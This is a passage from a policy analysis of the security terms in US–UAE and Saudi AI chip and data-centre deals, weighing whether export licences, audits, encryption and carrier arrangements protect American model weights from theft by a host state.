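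Anthropic's announcement had no separate rules for overseas sites. OpenAI and Oracle don't appear to have published network-security commitments specific to Stargate UAE. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, and Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, contributed to the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, but that doesn't commit their companies to following it.

### The security terms of the Gulf deals

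The published terms mainly cover American chips and who can use them. When the United States approved chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE in late 2024, the licence restricted access by people from countries under American arms embargoes, according to Verdict. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* lists other licence requirements that G42 described to visiting researchers that year, including inspections, record-keeping, computer security monitoring, and reports to the US government when a company breaks the rules.

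Later licences came with even less public detail. Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* reported that Microsoft received another in September 2025 under what it called stringent safeguards, and that its president, Brad Smith, spoke of "very strict conditions". The US Commerce Department then let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors under "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Times of AI. Humain, a Saudi company, received a similar approval, but its security terms are even harder to find than the Emirati ones.

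The broader US–UAE agreement of May 2025 relies on a set of rules called the Regulated Technology Environment. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington described extensive physical and digital protections, regular audits, third-party checks and active oversight by both governments. At a meeting in March 2026, the United States promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

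G42 says its measures in this environment include control over who can enter or log in, staff screening, continuous monitoring, and the separation of regulated systems from others. In February 2026 the company announced the chip-tracking system it is now testing with US partners, as The Circuit reported in *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). The system uses cryptography to prove what the chips have done. G42 doesn't mention encrypting the links to the outside world.

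Microsoft and G42 also signed their own binding agreement after consulting both governments (Microsoft, 2024). It commits them to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers. Microsoft has described what the agreement covers but doesn't appear to have published the full text.

| Terms | Carriers | Encryption | Monitoring |
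|---|---|---|---|
| US export licences | Not in the public accounts | Reported for Microsoft-operated sites, without details of the links | Inspections, security monitoring and reports |
| US–UAE agreement | Not in the public description | Not in the public description | Audits and oversight by both governments |
| G42's environment | Not mentioned | For tracking chip use | Continuous monitoring and logs |
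| Microsoft–G42 agreement | Not in the public description | At most implied by cybersecurity and data protection | A compliance system based on auditing standards |

G42's security controls might still cover telecom carriers. The company told the CSIS researchers that it had adopted more than 100 controls from SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of roughly a thousand security measures. One entry in the catalogue covers encryption in transit, and another contains a warning that commercial telecom services may increase risk "despite contract security provisions". G42 hasn't published which controls it chose, so it's unclear whether they include either of these.

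The most specific public claim about encryption comes from Core42, G42's cloud company, which told the researchers that it encrypts data on Microsoft's Emirati cloud so that foreign governments can't read it, even if they use their own laws to obtain it. This protects Emirati customers from the US government, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the Emirati government from reading an American tenant's data.

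The treatment of Huawei also suggests that the negotiators were thinking mainly about data centres. To reassure Washington, G42 removed Chinese equipment that it valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including Huawei's, from its sites. But Etisalat signed a memorandum with Huawei in February 2024 to work on energy-efficient networks, according to CSIS. A third state looking for a way into the carrier might find Huawei equipment in an exchange useful, although the equipment doesn't let anyone read encrypted traffic and there is no public evidence that it has exposed a tenant.

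### Are the terms enough?

Supporters of the deals think inspection and self-interest make the Gulf sites acceptable. Al Otaiba compares the arrangement with the UAE's American weapons and its civilian nuclear programme, which both involve strict safeguards. Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, told Congress that G42's tracking would provide "an unprecedented level of transparency", in testimony quoted by the UAE Embassy. G42 also says its controls go further than its licences require. The CSIS researchers toured one of its data centres and found nothing to contradict the claim that its security matched normal American commercial practice, but they couldn't fully verify it. The UAE government paid some of the delegation's travel costs but had no part in writing the findings.

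The comparison with weapons and reactors has a weakness, because an inspector can find a missing aircraft, fuel rod or chip by counting, but someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place. A system that tracks each token on a chip might miss a person copying a file from storage, and an auditor at the data centre wouldn't see a tap in Etisalat's exchange. G42 promoted its security to Washington as assurance "against diversion", according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, but keeping chips out of China is a different task from preventing someone from copying weights out of Abu Dhabi.

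The opposing view is that no contract can make up for a host state's control of the land and the network. CSIS warns that hosting weights abroad increases the risk of theft, particularly if site or IT security is inadequate. RAND's standards further support this view. To protect against leading cyber powers, RAND calls for four independent layers of security, each able to hold even if the others fail completely. In Abu Dhabi, the national security adviser controls the company that probably owns the building, and a federal fund holds a majority of both carriers. One government could therefore undermine the guards, the locked cable room and the exchange, even though they look like three separate layers.

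Supporters can answer that the tenant can add its own protections. Its encryption devices don't become weaker because Etisalat owns the fibre, and a hardware limit on output works even if the carrier is dishonest. American sites aren't safe from foreign states either, and the CSIS researchers ask whether commercial security will be enough in both countries. The supporters' answer is convincing for the network alone, because a carrier that sees only well-encrypted traffic can't steal weights from it.

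Relying on Gulf carriers is harder to justify when one party controls both the network and the building that houses the tenant's devices. Someone with access to the room could replace the cable that enforces an output limit, or connect a server to another fibre. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of current AI chips don't design their protections to withstand physical attacks. An American company that owned its building and employed its own guards would have a much better case for relying on these carriers than one that rented both its machines and its building from G42.

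The United States could improve the terms without asking the UAE to change its carriers. It could require each tenant to run its own encryption, and have auditors test the output limits and check every fibre entering the building against a list. Auditing Etisalat's exchanges would be harder to negotiate, because few governments would let another country inspect the rooms where they carry out wiretaps. UAE officials also told the Americans in March that they wanted closer alignment with US technology and standards while preserving their country's sovereign decisions, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026).
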